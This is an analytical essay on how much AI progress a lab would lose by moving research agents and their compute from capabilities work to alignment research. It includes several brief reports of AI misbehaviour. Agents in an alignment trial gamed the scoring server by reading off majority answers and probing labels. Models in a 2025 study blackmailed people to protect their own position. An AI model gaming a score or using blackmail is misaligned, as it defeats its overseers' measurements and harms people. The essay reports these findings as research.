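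The amount of code researchers write is a better measure in one respect, since it doesn't depend on how fast they think they work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's overall productivity. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, a researcher who produces eight times the code and the same amount of everything else is √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

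This result hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between those two kinds of labor, not between labor and experiment compute. If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little unless the other work keeps up, so researchers would spend less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code in 17% of their working time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast. If σ is 3, they would spend 95% of their time coding and need to be only 4.2 times as fast. Overall productivity rises by a factor of 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

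The code's value is a bigger source of uncertainty. AI may speed up unimportant code much more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses nearly twice as many lines for the same job, as it may have done in METR's experiment with programmers, the range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. Because agents make coding easy and fun, people may also write code that adds little to research. Kwa's central guess is a gain of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

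This is far below Cotra's 10, and the difference in dates explains only part of the gap. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter, so it was probably higher again by October. Even if it had doubled to 16 times the old level, that alone would make researchers only 4 times as productive on Kwa's assumptions. Agents also help with more than code, but to reach 10, they would have to make the rest of researchers' work about six times as fast, including reading, deciding what to try and interpreting results. That is hard to believe, given how badly agents have done in tests that require them to judge their own results.

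The labor gain may therefore have been well below a factor of 10. If so, and if the overall pace doubled with no unusual growth in experiment compute, labor matters more than Cotra assumed. With 4 times the labor and algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, the labor exponent would be 0.66, and diverting a fifth of the labor would slow algorithmic progress by 14%. Alternatively, something besides labor may have contributed more to the acceleration than METR thought.

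### Whether experiment compute rose too

Tadepalli thinks chips for experiments did. His argument uses Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI multiplies a lab's research labor by m, an extra chip for experiments becomes m^0.55 times as valuable, because more ideas are waiting to be tested. If the price of chips and the value the lab places on progress haven't changed, the lab should add chips until the value of one more falls back to its price. This happens when experiment compute has also risen m-fold.

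The two exponents add up to 1, so algorithmic progress goes m times as fast when labor and experiment compute both grow m-fold. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of that gain and experiment compute contributes 45%. METR credited 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

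Extra experiment compute also reduces the labor needed. With these exponents, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labor if compute stays on its old path. If compute rises above that path by the same factor as labor, 2.5 times the labor is enough, which matches Kwa's central guess for the spring. So Tadepalli's account can explain a doubled overall pace without assuming that researchers are ten times as fast.

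The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and Barlark gives Tadepalli's own estimates of how wrong they would have to be.

- **The price of chips stays constant.** A lab gets more chips for experiments by buying them or by taking them from training runs and customers, and each further chip is likely to cost more. AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of one more chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share would stay under 75% even with a fourfold rise.
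- **The lab adjusts quickly.** For AI's share to reach 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if labs paid so little attention to how they divide their compute.
- **The labor exponent isn't much higher than 0.55.** A value near 0.9 would restore most of AI's share, but labs spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a value below 0.55.

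The second assumption is weaker than Tadepalli allows. A lab can watch its compute closely and still be unable to get more, because chips have been scarce and large orders take time. Labs' spending also doesn't match what extra inputs seem to be worth, and a critic of Whitfill and Wu put the gap at about ninefold for Anthropic. This mismatch suggests that labs can be far from the ideal mix of inputs for years.

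Total spending on compute doesn't show whether experiment compute caused the acceleration. To explain an acceleration, experiment compute must have grown faster than it did before. Anthropic's compute spending rose about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to $6.8 billion in 2025, and the latest quarter equals close to $40 billion a year. That last increase is perhaps a little steeper than the earlier trend, although the figures may not count exactly the same things, and it isn't obviously large enough to explain a doubling. But the totals include the compute used to serve customers, so Anthropic could have given experiments a larger share without changing the trend in total spending.

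Tadepalli suggests that he and METR could both be right if METR credited AI with the effects of the extra experiment compute, which the lab had reason to add only once AI had made its researchers faster. Doing so would be reasonable in an estimate of how Anthropic would have done without AI. It could also affect how Anthropic's safety policy applies, because Cotra describes the policy as having a threshold for a doubling caused by AI rather than by faster growth in compute or other inputs. But it would overstate what a lab loses by diverting agents, because the lab would still have the experiment chips.

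Tadepalli's reading attributes less of the past acceleration to AI, but it keeps a labor exponent of 0.55, so diverting a fifth of the labor would still slow algorithmic progress by 12%. By the same logic, a lab with less labor would eventually want to run fewer experiments. If it also cut experiment compute by a fifth, algorithmic progress would slow by the full 20%, but the lab could use the freed chips for something else.

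### What OpenAI's agents succeed at

OpenAI hasn't had an outside assessment like METR's. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Its November report gives more detail on which tasks its agents can do.

The average success rate on research tasks of two to four hours was 46% in October, double the 23% that OpenAI measured in March, but success varies widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

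Checking training runs can occupy only a limited number of agents, because the number of runs depends mainly on chips and a second agent watching the same run adds little. Better inference code, by contrast, would let the same chips produce more text for customers, for research agents and for models that practise tasks during training. OpenAI's agents are good at checking runs but still poor at some of the work that would get more out of scarce chips. Moving an agent that fails three times out of four to alignment work loses little progress, but that may change quickly if success rates keep doubling.

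Repeated attempts give another reason to expect diminishing returns. If an agent succeeds at a task 46% of the time, a second independent attempt raises the chance of at least one success by 25 percentage points, to 71%, and a third raises it by only 13, to 84%. Real attempts add less, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way and someone still has to work out which attempt succeeded.

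### What the acceleration implies for diversion

At face value, Cotra's figures imply that ten times the labor made algorithmic progress about 2.75 times as fast, using the midpoint of her initial range. That gives a labor exponent of ln(2.75)/ln(10), or 0.44, so diverting a fifth of the labor would slow algorithmic progress by about 9%. However, part of the tenfold increase only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If labor and compute have equal weights, as Cotra assumes, the slowdown is the usual 10.6%.

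The uncertainty in METR's estimate and in the labor gain matters much more than this adjustment. The next table shows the slowdown from diverting a fifth of the labor for different values of both. It assumes that algorithms supplied two-thirds of progress at the old pace, that labor caused the whole acceleration, and that experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Algorithmic pace | Slowdown if labor rose 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
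|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 11.9% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 17.5% | 12.6% | 9.8% |

If labor caused only 80% of the gain in the middle row, it sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.2, and the slowdown at ten times the labor falls from 8.5% to about 7%.

Extra experiment compute could lower these figures a good deal further. Let k be the factor by which experiment compute rose beyond its old trend. The labor exponent a then has to satisfy

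2.75 = 10^a × k^(1 − a)

If experiment compute stayed on its trend (k = 1), a is 0.44, as before. If it rose to 1.5 times the trend, a falls to 0.32 and the slowdown to 7%. At twice the trend, a is 0.20 and the slowdown is 4%. At 2.75 times the trend, the same data would fit a lab in which extra labor contributed nothing. That is implausible, since Anthropic's researchers describe trying many ideas that they once had no time to code. But anyone without figures for Anthropic's experiment compute can't separate the effect of labor from that of compute, and a modest error in estimating that compute changes the estimate of a by more than half.

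The acceleration also can't show how quickly the value of extra labor is falling. With ten times the labor, a CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 makes algorithmic progress 2.45 times as fast, almost exactly what a doubled overall pace requires. A Cobb–Douglas function with a labor exponent of 0.40 fits equally well. Diverting a fifth of that labor slows algorithmic progress by 6.3% under the first function and 8.5% under the second. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a bottleneck so strong that Forethought considers it implausible, in which no amount of labor could make algorithmic progress more than about six times as fast on the same chips.

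The two functions give increasingly different results as labor grows. With a hundred times the old labor and no extra chips, the Cobb–Douglas function predicts an overall pace 4.5 times the old one, and the CES function predicts about 3 times. Diverting a fifth of the labor would then still cause an 8.5% loss under the first function, but only a 3.1% loss under the second. Anthropic could start to test which function is more accurate by comparing teams that received many more agents with teams that didn't, while giving both the same chips for experiments.

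All these percentages are calculated as if a 20% cut in agents were a 20% cut in research labor. But Cotra's figure is for serial labor, and moving agents to alignment work mostly removes parallel labor. Under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule, a 20% cut in agents is equivalent to about a 10% cut in serial labor, which lowers the 9% slowdown calculated from Cotra's figures to about 5%.

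## Whether agents are surplus when they run on the same chips as experiments

The slowdown calculations so far remove agents from capabilities research without changing the lab's experiments. But the lab could instead switch those agents off and run more experiments on their chips, so the agents are surplus only if the extra experiments would add little. That depends on how the lab divides its chips between agents and experiments.

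### A budget shared between agents and experiments

The following example is a derivation with illustrative numbers, not an estimate for any real lab. A lab has a research budget of 1, measured in chip time. It spends E on experiments and A on agents, so E + A = 1. Agents supply all the labor, and progress follows a Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = E^(1 − a) × A^a

One more unit of chip time adds a × Y/A to progress if it runs agents and (1 − a) × Y/E if it runs experiments. As long as these amounts differ, the lab gains by moving chips to whichever use adds more. They are equal when A = a, so the best split gives agents a share of the chips equal to the labor exponent.

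At that split, the last chip running agents is worth as much as the last chip running experiments, so the lab has no surplus agents, whatever the value of a.

Suppose compute limits progress tightly, so a is only 0.1 and agents get 10% of the chips. If the lab diverts half of its agents along with their chips, progress slows by 6.7%, since 0.5^0.1 is about 0.933. The lab can reduce the slowdown to 5% by moving some chips from experiments to the remaining agents, until agents again have 10% of the 95% of chips that are left. If a is 0.55, agents get 55% of the chips, and diverting half of them slows progress by 32%, or 27.5% after rebalancing.

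| Labor exponent and agents' share of chips | Slowdown from diverting half the agents | After rebalancing | Slowdown from diverting a fifth | After rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 5% | 2.2% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 18.8% | 15% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 0.55 | 31.7% | 27.5% | 11.5% | 11% |

After rebalancing, each 1% of the budget that leaves capabilities research slows progress by 1% in every row. Diverting half the agents slows progress only slightly in the top row, but only because those agents use few chips. Taking the same number of chips from experiments would slow it just as much. So a lab under strong compute limits has few agents to divert, rather than many idle ones.

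This changes the argument for diversion without refuting it. A lab might accept a 5% slowdown, and 5% of a frontier lab's research chips could run a lot of agents. But the lab would bear that whole slowdown, because the agents would be using chips that could have run experiments.

The CES function leads to the same conclusion. Let q be the amount of labor that a unit of chip time supplies when it runs agents. With equal weights, the best ratio of agent compute to experiment compute is

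A/E = q^(σ − 1)

When σ is below 1, this ratio falls as agents become more productive. At ρ = −0.4, agents get half of the chips when q is 1, 34% when q is 10, and 21% when q is 100. The lab gets much more labor from fewer chips and uses the rest for experiments. When q is 100, diverting a fifth of the agents takes 4.2% of the chips, so progress slows by 4.2% after the lab rebalances. This is more than the earlier figure of 3.1% for a hundredfold increase in labor at this ρ, because that lab had more labor per experiment than a lab would choose if it had to run the labor on its own chips.

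The example leaves out people, who don't run on chips. If human researchers have an exponent of 0.3, agents and experiments share the remaining 0.7, and losing 5% of the chips slows progress by about 3.5%. The slowdown is even smaller if doubling every input less than doubles progress. But both changes make chips less valuable for experiments as well as for agents, so neither is a reason for the lab to take chips from agents in particular.

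### Models that separate the uses of compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the closest published treatment in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their model has separate terms for human labor, experiment compute, agent compute and training compute. They show that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's percentage effect still equals its share of research spending when agent compute is included. Their result doesn't depend on a Cobb–Douglas function. If the lab doesn't optimise perfectly, its spending shares still show what it believes its inputs are worth.

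So agents' share of research spending would be a good guide to what a lab expects to lose by diverting them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share and assumed it was still small. They do quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July.

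Another formula in the paper allows a rough check on whether labs run too many agents. In it, the percentage gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals γ times agents' share of spending. γ measures how well better models substitute for more copies, and older studies put it between 0.15 and 0.3. Staff in Anthropic's survey reported a fourfold gain, from which Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point made staff about 9% more productive. Research as a whole must have gained less, because it also needs chips. If we guess that it gained 3% per point, agents should have received 10% to 20% of research spending, and a lab that spent less than that on them had too few. This is weak evidence, because the survey probably overstates the gain and the estimate of γ combines two studies of different tasks and models.

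The paper is mainly about whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips. It estimates that this would take a 15% gain in research effort per point, and that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. It doesn't model alignment research or a lab dividing a fixed stock of chips. It also leaves open how labor and experiment compute combine, so its shares are a better guide to small diversions than to large ones.

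Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the compute that runs agents. In this model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, people must do the rest, and the tasks complement one another. However many agents the lab runs, it can't multiply its research capacity by more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the limit is about 2.1 if AI can do a quarter of the tasks.

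Agents can become plentiful here because they are concentrated in the tasks they can do. Suppose a lab has 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, as OpenAI had in August, and that each is worth a day of a person's work, which is a generous assumption. If AI can do a quarter of the tasks, then by the formula for research capacity the lab has 1.85 times the capacity it would have without agents, which is already close to the limit. Diverting half the agents would reduce this capacity by only 6%.

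That is the best theoretical case for surplus agents, but it holds only if the agents' chips have no other use. Tadepalli notes that the model omits experiment compute, and leaves the question of how to divide chips among their uses to future research. A lab that could run experiments on the same chips would have stopped adding agents earlier. The omission also affects the paper's main result, that a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, because a shortage of experiments could prevent some of those explosions.

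### What agents cost and how many a lab can run

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By November the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's later report. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for top users. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price.

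The median also understates the average. The August figures alone imply an average of at least $940, even if the lower half of researchers used nothing.

By a rough calculation, agents might account for about 5% of a lab's research compute. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers who each use an average of $4,000 worth of agents a day at list price, and running them costs the lab half that. Its agents then cost $1 billion a year. That is 5% of its research compute if it spends $20 billion a year on that compute, about half of Anthropic's current spending on all compute. Every input is a guess or comes from a different lab, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

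If agents ran on only about 5% of the chips, they would be unlikely to be surplus. The acceleration at Anthropic suggested a labor exponent of about 0.44, if labor caused all of it. Unless people still account for most of that exponent, the best split would give agents much more than 5% of the chips, and each chip that runs agents adds more to progress than one that runs experiments. Diverting agents would then slow progress more per chip than taking chips from experiments.

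The rapid growth in agent use fits this explanation. Emberson found that agent use was doubling about every month. At that rate, a 5% share of a lab's compute would grow to 40% in three months if the lab's total compute stayed the same. That can't go on for long. As agents take up more of the chips, the value of adding another agent should fall towards the value of using the same chips for experiments, and a lab that adds too many agents could end up with a surplus.

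By August, agents hadn't reduced the number of experiments at OpenAI. The number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, and the count doesn't measure how large the experiments were. Agents can also save experiment time. Staff told OpenAI that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers with their experiments.

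The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A given amount of raw computing power therefore now provides about 1.8 times as much capacity for agents. In the CES example with ρ = −0.4, an increase of that size in q would not make agents surplus. A lab would use 50% more agent labor per unit of experiment compute, but would reduce the ratio of agent chips to experiment chips by 15%.

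Forecasts of future agent numbers need the same caution. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the compute chipmakers produce over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. This is how many agents the hardware could support, but a chip running an experiment can't run an agent at the same time.

### Chips that run agents better than experiments

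The example assumes that any chip can run either agents or experiments. If some chips could run agents but not experiments, a lab might have surplus agents even while short of experiment compute.

There are technical reasons to expect some specialisation. A model writes text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the session from memory. Training processes many tokens at once, so it depends more on arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore compares chips by memory and communication as well as raw speed. Agents need a lot of memory because their sessions are long. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes long sessions filling the fastest memory, which forces operators to move part of the record to slower memory. Agent workloads also vary widely in how much memory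 they need per unit of arithmetic, and *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for building data centres from a mixture of hardware for this reason.

Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 to license the chip company Groq's technology for running models and hire its core team, according to TechNews' *推理經濟時代來臨* (2026).

But specialised chips wouldn't completely separate agents from experiments. In many reinforcement learning experiments, models generate large amounts of text as they practise tasks, and chips designed for agents could do that part. Those chips could also serve customers, in which case the lab would give up revenue instead of experiments by diverting agents. A lab with too many chips that were good only for running models could also order a different mix next time, so the surplus would last only until the new chips arrived. Anthropic moves work among three kinds of chip, which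 suggests that few of its chips are yet so specialised that they can run only agents.

### Spare capacity at quiet hours

Labs need enough chips to serve customers at the busiest time of day. If average demand were 70% of the peak (an invented figure), 30% of the serving capacity would be idle on average. Agents could be well suited to this idle capacity, because a lab can pause most of them when demand rises. A large training run needs thousands of chips together for weeks, so it can't use a few spare hours.

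Small experiments, however, can run on the serving chips during quiet hours. Each TasteVal task needed only one chip, and a lab could run thousands of tests of that size overnight. So agents would be surplus at those hours only if the lab had already run every small test worth running or had no good way to move experiments on and off the serving chips.

The amount of capacity that sits idle at night isn't publicly known, but it is probably shrinking. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for the long sessions that agents need, and expects the shortage to raise prices for the most capable models. A lab could then sell its idle overnight capacity to customers willing to wait. Giving that capacity to alignment research would cost the lab more revenue, but it still wouldn't directly slow capabilities progress.

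### Contracts and habits that slow reallocation

A lab can have surplus agents for a while if its allocation is out of date. Suppose a is 0.1, so agents should get 10% of the chips, but they have 20% because teams hold on to what they were given. Diverting 1% of the research budget from agents slows progress by only 0.5%. If agents had just 5% of the chips, the same diversion would slow it by 2.2%.

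The low figure is a little misleading, though, because the lab could fix how it divides its chips without doing any alignment research. Moving half the agents' chips to experiments would speed up progress by 3.7%. Moving them to alignment instead would slow progress by 6.7% compared with the lab's current pace, but by 10% compared with the pace it could have reached with that change. The right comparison depends on whether the lab would otherwise have moved the chips to experiments.

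OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that when one project loses access to chips, most of them are reassigned to other projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement-learning workloads it studied, the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls.

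This is good evidence that chips don't stay idle for long at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that an additional chip would be equally useful wherever it was assigned. The chips moved between models within one kind of training, not between agents and experiments, and the data don't show whether the replacement work was as useful. Chips also aren't always reassigned so quickly. After a wider shutdown on 20 July, reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to a more secure environment, and OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks.

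Labs can also move chips into agent work quickly. By June 2026, the median use of agents in OpenAI's research department, measured by the text they produced, was 56 times its November 2025 level. New chips alone could hardly explain that, since the world's capacity for agents grew less than fivefold in a year. OpenAI must have given agents a larger share of its chips, reduced the compute they need, or both. If habits are slowing this shift, labs are running too few agents.

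### Too many agents on the same work

Parallel agents often duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model allows for this with an exponent on total research, but the data can't separate that exponent from the other parameters, so the paper doesn't estimate how serious the duplication is.

If each extra agent adds less than the one before, a well-run lab stops adding agents sooner and gives the chips to experiments, so falling returns alone don't produce a surplus. A surplus can arise when a researcher who launches fifty more agents sees what they find but doesn't know that a colleague's agents would have found the same things. If researchers don't have to give up experiments in exchange, together they may run more agents than the lab would choose.

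In August, the heaviest tenth of agent users at OpenAI each ran agents at least eleven times as much as the median user. If output rises with the square root of the number of agents, and everyone does similar work, a user at eleven times the median gets about 30% as much from the last dollar of agent time as the median user does. Taking agents from the heaviest users first would then sacrifice much less output than cutting everyone's use by the same percentage. But the heaviest users may run more agents because agents suit their work better, in which case their last dollar could be worth as much as anyone's.

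A shortage of human attention can also leave agents with little to do. Over the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. However, an agent waiting for a person uses few chips, so moving it to alignment work frees little compute, and it may need just as much attention there.

Managers inside the labs could provide better evidence with fairly little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A lab could also let each team trade time on the chips that run its agents for an equal amount of chip time for experiments. Teams that traded away many of their agents would have had a surplus, while diverting agents from teams that wanted the opposite trade would slow capability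 progress the most.

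## How much compute alignment research by diverted agents would need

Moving an agent to alignment work also moves the chips it runs on, but the agent may need additional chips for experiments. If alignment research uses as many chips per agent as capabilities research, the lab must either leave its alignment agents short of chips for experiments or take more chips from capabilities research. The argument for diversion depends on the assumption that alignment research mostly needs labor.

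### Why alignment research looks cheap

Theoretical alignment research needs the least compute. A proof about what a training method can guarantee, or a precise definition of what it means for a model to deceive its developers, may need no experiments. Most alignment experiments have also been small. In the 2025 discussion where an early form of the argument appeared, one commenter knew of no safety experiment close to the scale of training a frontier model.

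Alignment also has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them, according to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the full account of Anthropic's April trial with alignment agents.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on how much progress depends on labor rather than compute, among other factors. The five safety areas average 8.1 and the five capabilities areas 4.5. Alignment theory scores 10, and better methods for the initial training of models score 2.1. The lowest safety score, 6.8 for research on supervising very capable AI, is only slightly above the highest capabilities score, 6.6 for building the software that turns a model into an agent. The scores are informed opinion rather than measurements, because they combine the author's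 judgement with ratings from three chatbots.

Published work also provides some evidence. A language model rated 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 307 used no AI models or needed only models well behind the frontier. More capable models strengthened another 157, and only 13 had a central result that depended on frontier models. These counts understate how much alignment research needs frontier models, because researchers without access to the best models can't publish work that requires them. The frontier-dependent share was 7.3% among the most-cited quarter of the papers, compared with 2.7% overall. The ratings also describe how capable a model the work needed, not how many chip-hours it used.

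Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Safety research received about 12% of the compute for AI-run research but only 6% of all research compute. If AI-run research used a quarter of the total (an invented figure), safety would have received only 4% of the remaining three-quarters. We would expect this difference if safety researchers rarely train large models, though Anthropic's cautious way of counting safety work may explain part of it.

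### Full interpretability and work on frontier models

The best-known counterexample comes from research on the internal workings of models. A feature is a pattern of activity in a network that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular city or a bug in code. To find features, researchers can run a model on a lot of text, record its internal activity, and train a second network to break that activity into separate patterns. Finding rarer features takes more text and a larger second network.

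In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wrote that it had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. A lab that needed to do this for each new model would need more than twice the compute that training alone takes.

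Few research projects need every feature, though. A team that wants to know how a model represents one kind of dishonesty can search for only the relevant features. In the same set of safety papers, about 86% of those on interpretability needed no frontier model. Completeness matters when a lab wants to show that a model has no dangerous hidden goal, since a partial search could miss it. So the 2024 estimate is a serious objection to plans that rely on a full account of a model's internals, but a weak objection to moving agents into interpretability research in general. The estimate is also based on 2024 methods, and agents could work on reducing the compute those methods need.

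Labs have said that safety research needs frontier models. In 2023, Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. These statements also justify the labs' main business, so they deserve some suspicion. In the rated papers, 47% of the labs' own safety work needed no more than older or smaller models.

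But some alignment questions require a capable model. Testing a supervision scheme on a model too weak to sabotage anything shows little about whether the scheme would catch skilled sabotage. These tests often involve running a frontier model the lab already has, which takes far less compute than training one.

Alignment research could also need more compute as models improve. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models identical competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, cheaper compute makes the outcome less safe if safety takes a growing share of compute as AI becomes more capable. If safety does take a growing share, figures from today's alignment projects would understate how much compute diverted agents will need later.

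### What nine alignment agents cost

The April trial cost about $18,000, which is the clearest figure for an alignment project run by agents. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a separate workspace, and all had access to a shared forum for results and a server that scored their answers. The weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose small models partly for speed, and each round of training took less than two hours.

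The $22 per agent-hour covers running Claude and training the small models. Even if all of it had gone to experiments, it would have been enough to rent only about nine H100 chips per agent at the prices used in TasteVal.

At this rate, an agent that runs all year costs about $193,000. The 6,600 agents that Anthropic moves to alignment in the earlier example would cost about $1.3 billion a year. That is about 3% of Anthropic's compute spending, which You puts at nearly $40 billion a year. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, the $1.3 billion is about 6% of research compute, roughly as much as safety research already uses.

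When agents and experiments share a budget, each 1% of research compute that leaves capabilities research slows progress by about 1% or less. Moving the agents along with compute for their experiments would therefore slow progress by up to about 6%. Part of that slowdown comes from the chips that run the agents, which they already used before the move. If running Claude accounts for half of the $22, the alignment experiments would add at most about 3 percentage points to the slowdown. That isn't negligible for a lab that expected diversion to have almost no effect on progress, but the lab would have nearly three times as many safety agents.

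The estimate holds only if other alignment work resembles this project. The project needed little compute partly because it used small models, and the results show the limits of that approach. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the researchers applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks, one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The other closed 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

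The test on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the weak supervisor's labels are wrong. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, because the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their way of measuring those preferences was too simple, and they tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence against the agents' methods.

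It does suggest that cheap discoveries will need more expensive tests afterwards. Some ideas can't be tested on small models first. Methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed in the trial because the small models weren't capable enough, though they might work on larger ones. The $18,000 therefore paid only for a search among ideas that work on models with 4 billion parameters.

### How many agents alignment research could absorb

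Theoretical alignment research needs compute only to run the agents themselves. Experiments on small or existing models need more. For example, a 2025 study tested whether existing models would blackmail people to protect their own position. DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, did so in 79% of trials in the main scenario. Alignment work that trains large models needs the most compute. OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment required a frontier reasoning model, o1, that had learned to reason about written safety rules before answering.

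The next table shows roughly how many agents each kind of work could use if a lab set aside $1 billion a year for alignment experiments. The middle row counts the whole $22 an hour from the April trial as the cost of experiments, so it is a cautious estimate for projects of that kind. The bottom row uses an invented figure of one $10 million training run a month for every ten agents.

| Kind of alignment work | Experiment compute per agent | Agents that $1 billion a year would support |
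|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | No limit from experiment compute |
| Small or existing models | Up to $193,000 a year | About 5,000 |
| Training large models | $12 million a year | About 80 |

So the premise that alignment needs few chips could be right for one research programme and badly wrong for another. The middle row also covers a wide range of costs, because an agent that runs thousands of long sessions with a frontier model could easily spend more than $22 an hour. A lab that moved several thousand agents to alignment would have to put nearly all of them on theory and modest experiments, and ration large training runs much as it does in capabilities research.

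A lab could get more compute for large alignment experiments by serving customers less, without slowing capabilities research. Gan models a regulator that limits how much service customers lose. In the baseline, moving extra compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic assumption. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research. The probabilities come from the model's assumptions about how fast safety knowledge grows, so they are weak evidence about the real risk. A coordinated slowdown would also free compute. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, although 51% then goes to serving customers.

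Agents doing alignment work that needs little compute may run out of suitable problems before they run out of chips. Nine agents nearly exhausted the weak-supervisor problem in five days. At that pace, 5,000 agents working in teams of nine would need about 550 new problems every five days, or about 40,000 a year, each with a reliable way to score results. Harder problems would last much longer, but people would still have to write thousands of them.

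Adding agents to the same problem is a poor substitute. When the researchers didn't give each agent a different starting direction, all nine soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even a vague suggestion helped. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance worked badly, because the list leaned towards a few popular approaches, and many of the ideas that sounded good failed in practice.

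### Problems without a reliable score

Agents can use up a lot of compute without producing anything useful if there is no good way to score their work. The April trial had a score, and the agents still found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some also changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn the correct labels. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they knew what a legitimate solution looked like.

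Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge the results. In some work, including a lot of capabilities research, they check whether a number has gone up. Much alignment research is closer to ordinary science, where people ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about that kind. Conceptual research is harder, because people can't test it by experiment or formal proof and have to rely on thinking about it. One example may be an argument that a training method will remain safe once models are much smarter than people. Conceptual research also needs the fewest chips, so the agents that need the least compute may produce results that are especially hard to trust.

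In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is quickly taking over well-specified work, such as running a standard test on a new model. Africa sees a shortage of people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and tell whether the question captures the worry. Three of the five research agendas that Africa considered still lacked the right precise questions, by their own account. Africa expected AI to make the work of framing such questions perhaps twice as productive over the following 18 months, and advised funders to stop paying for extra implementation capacity.

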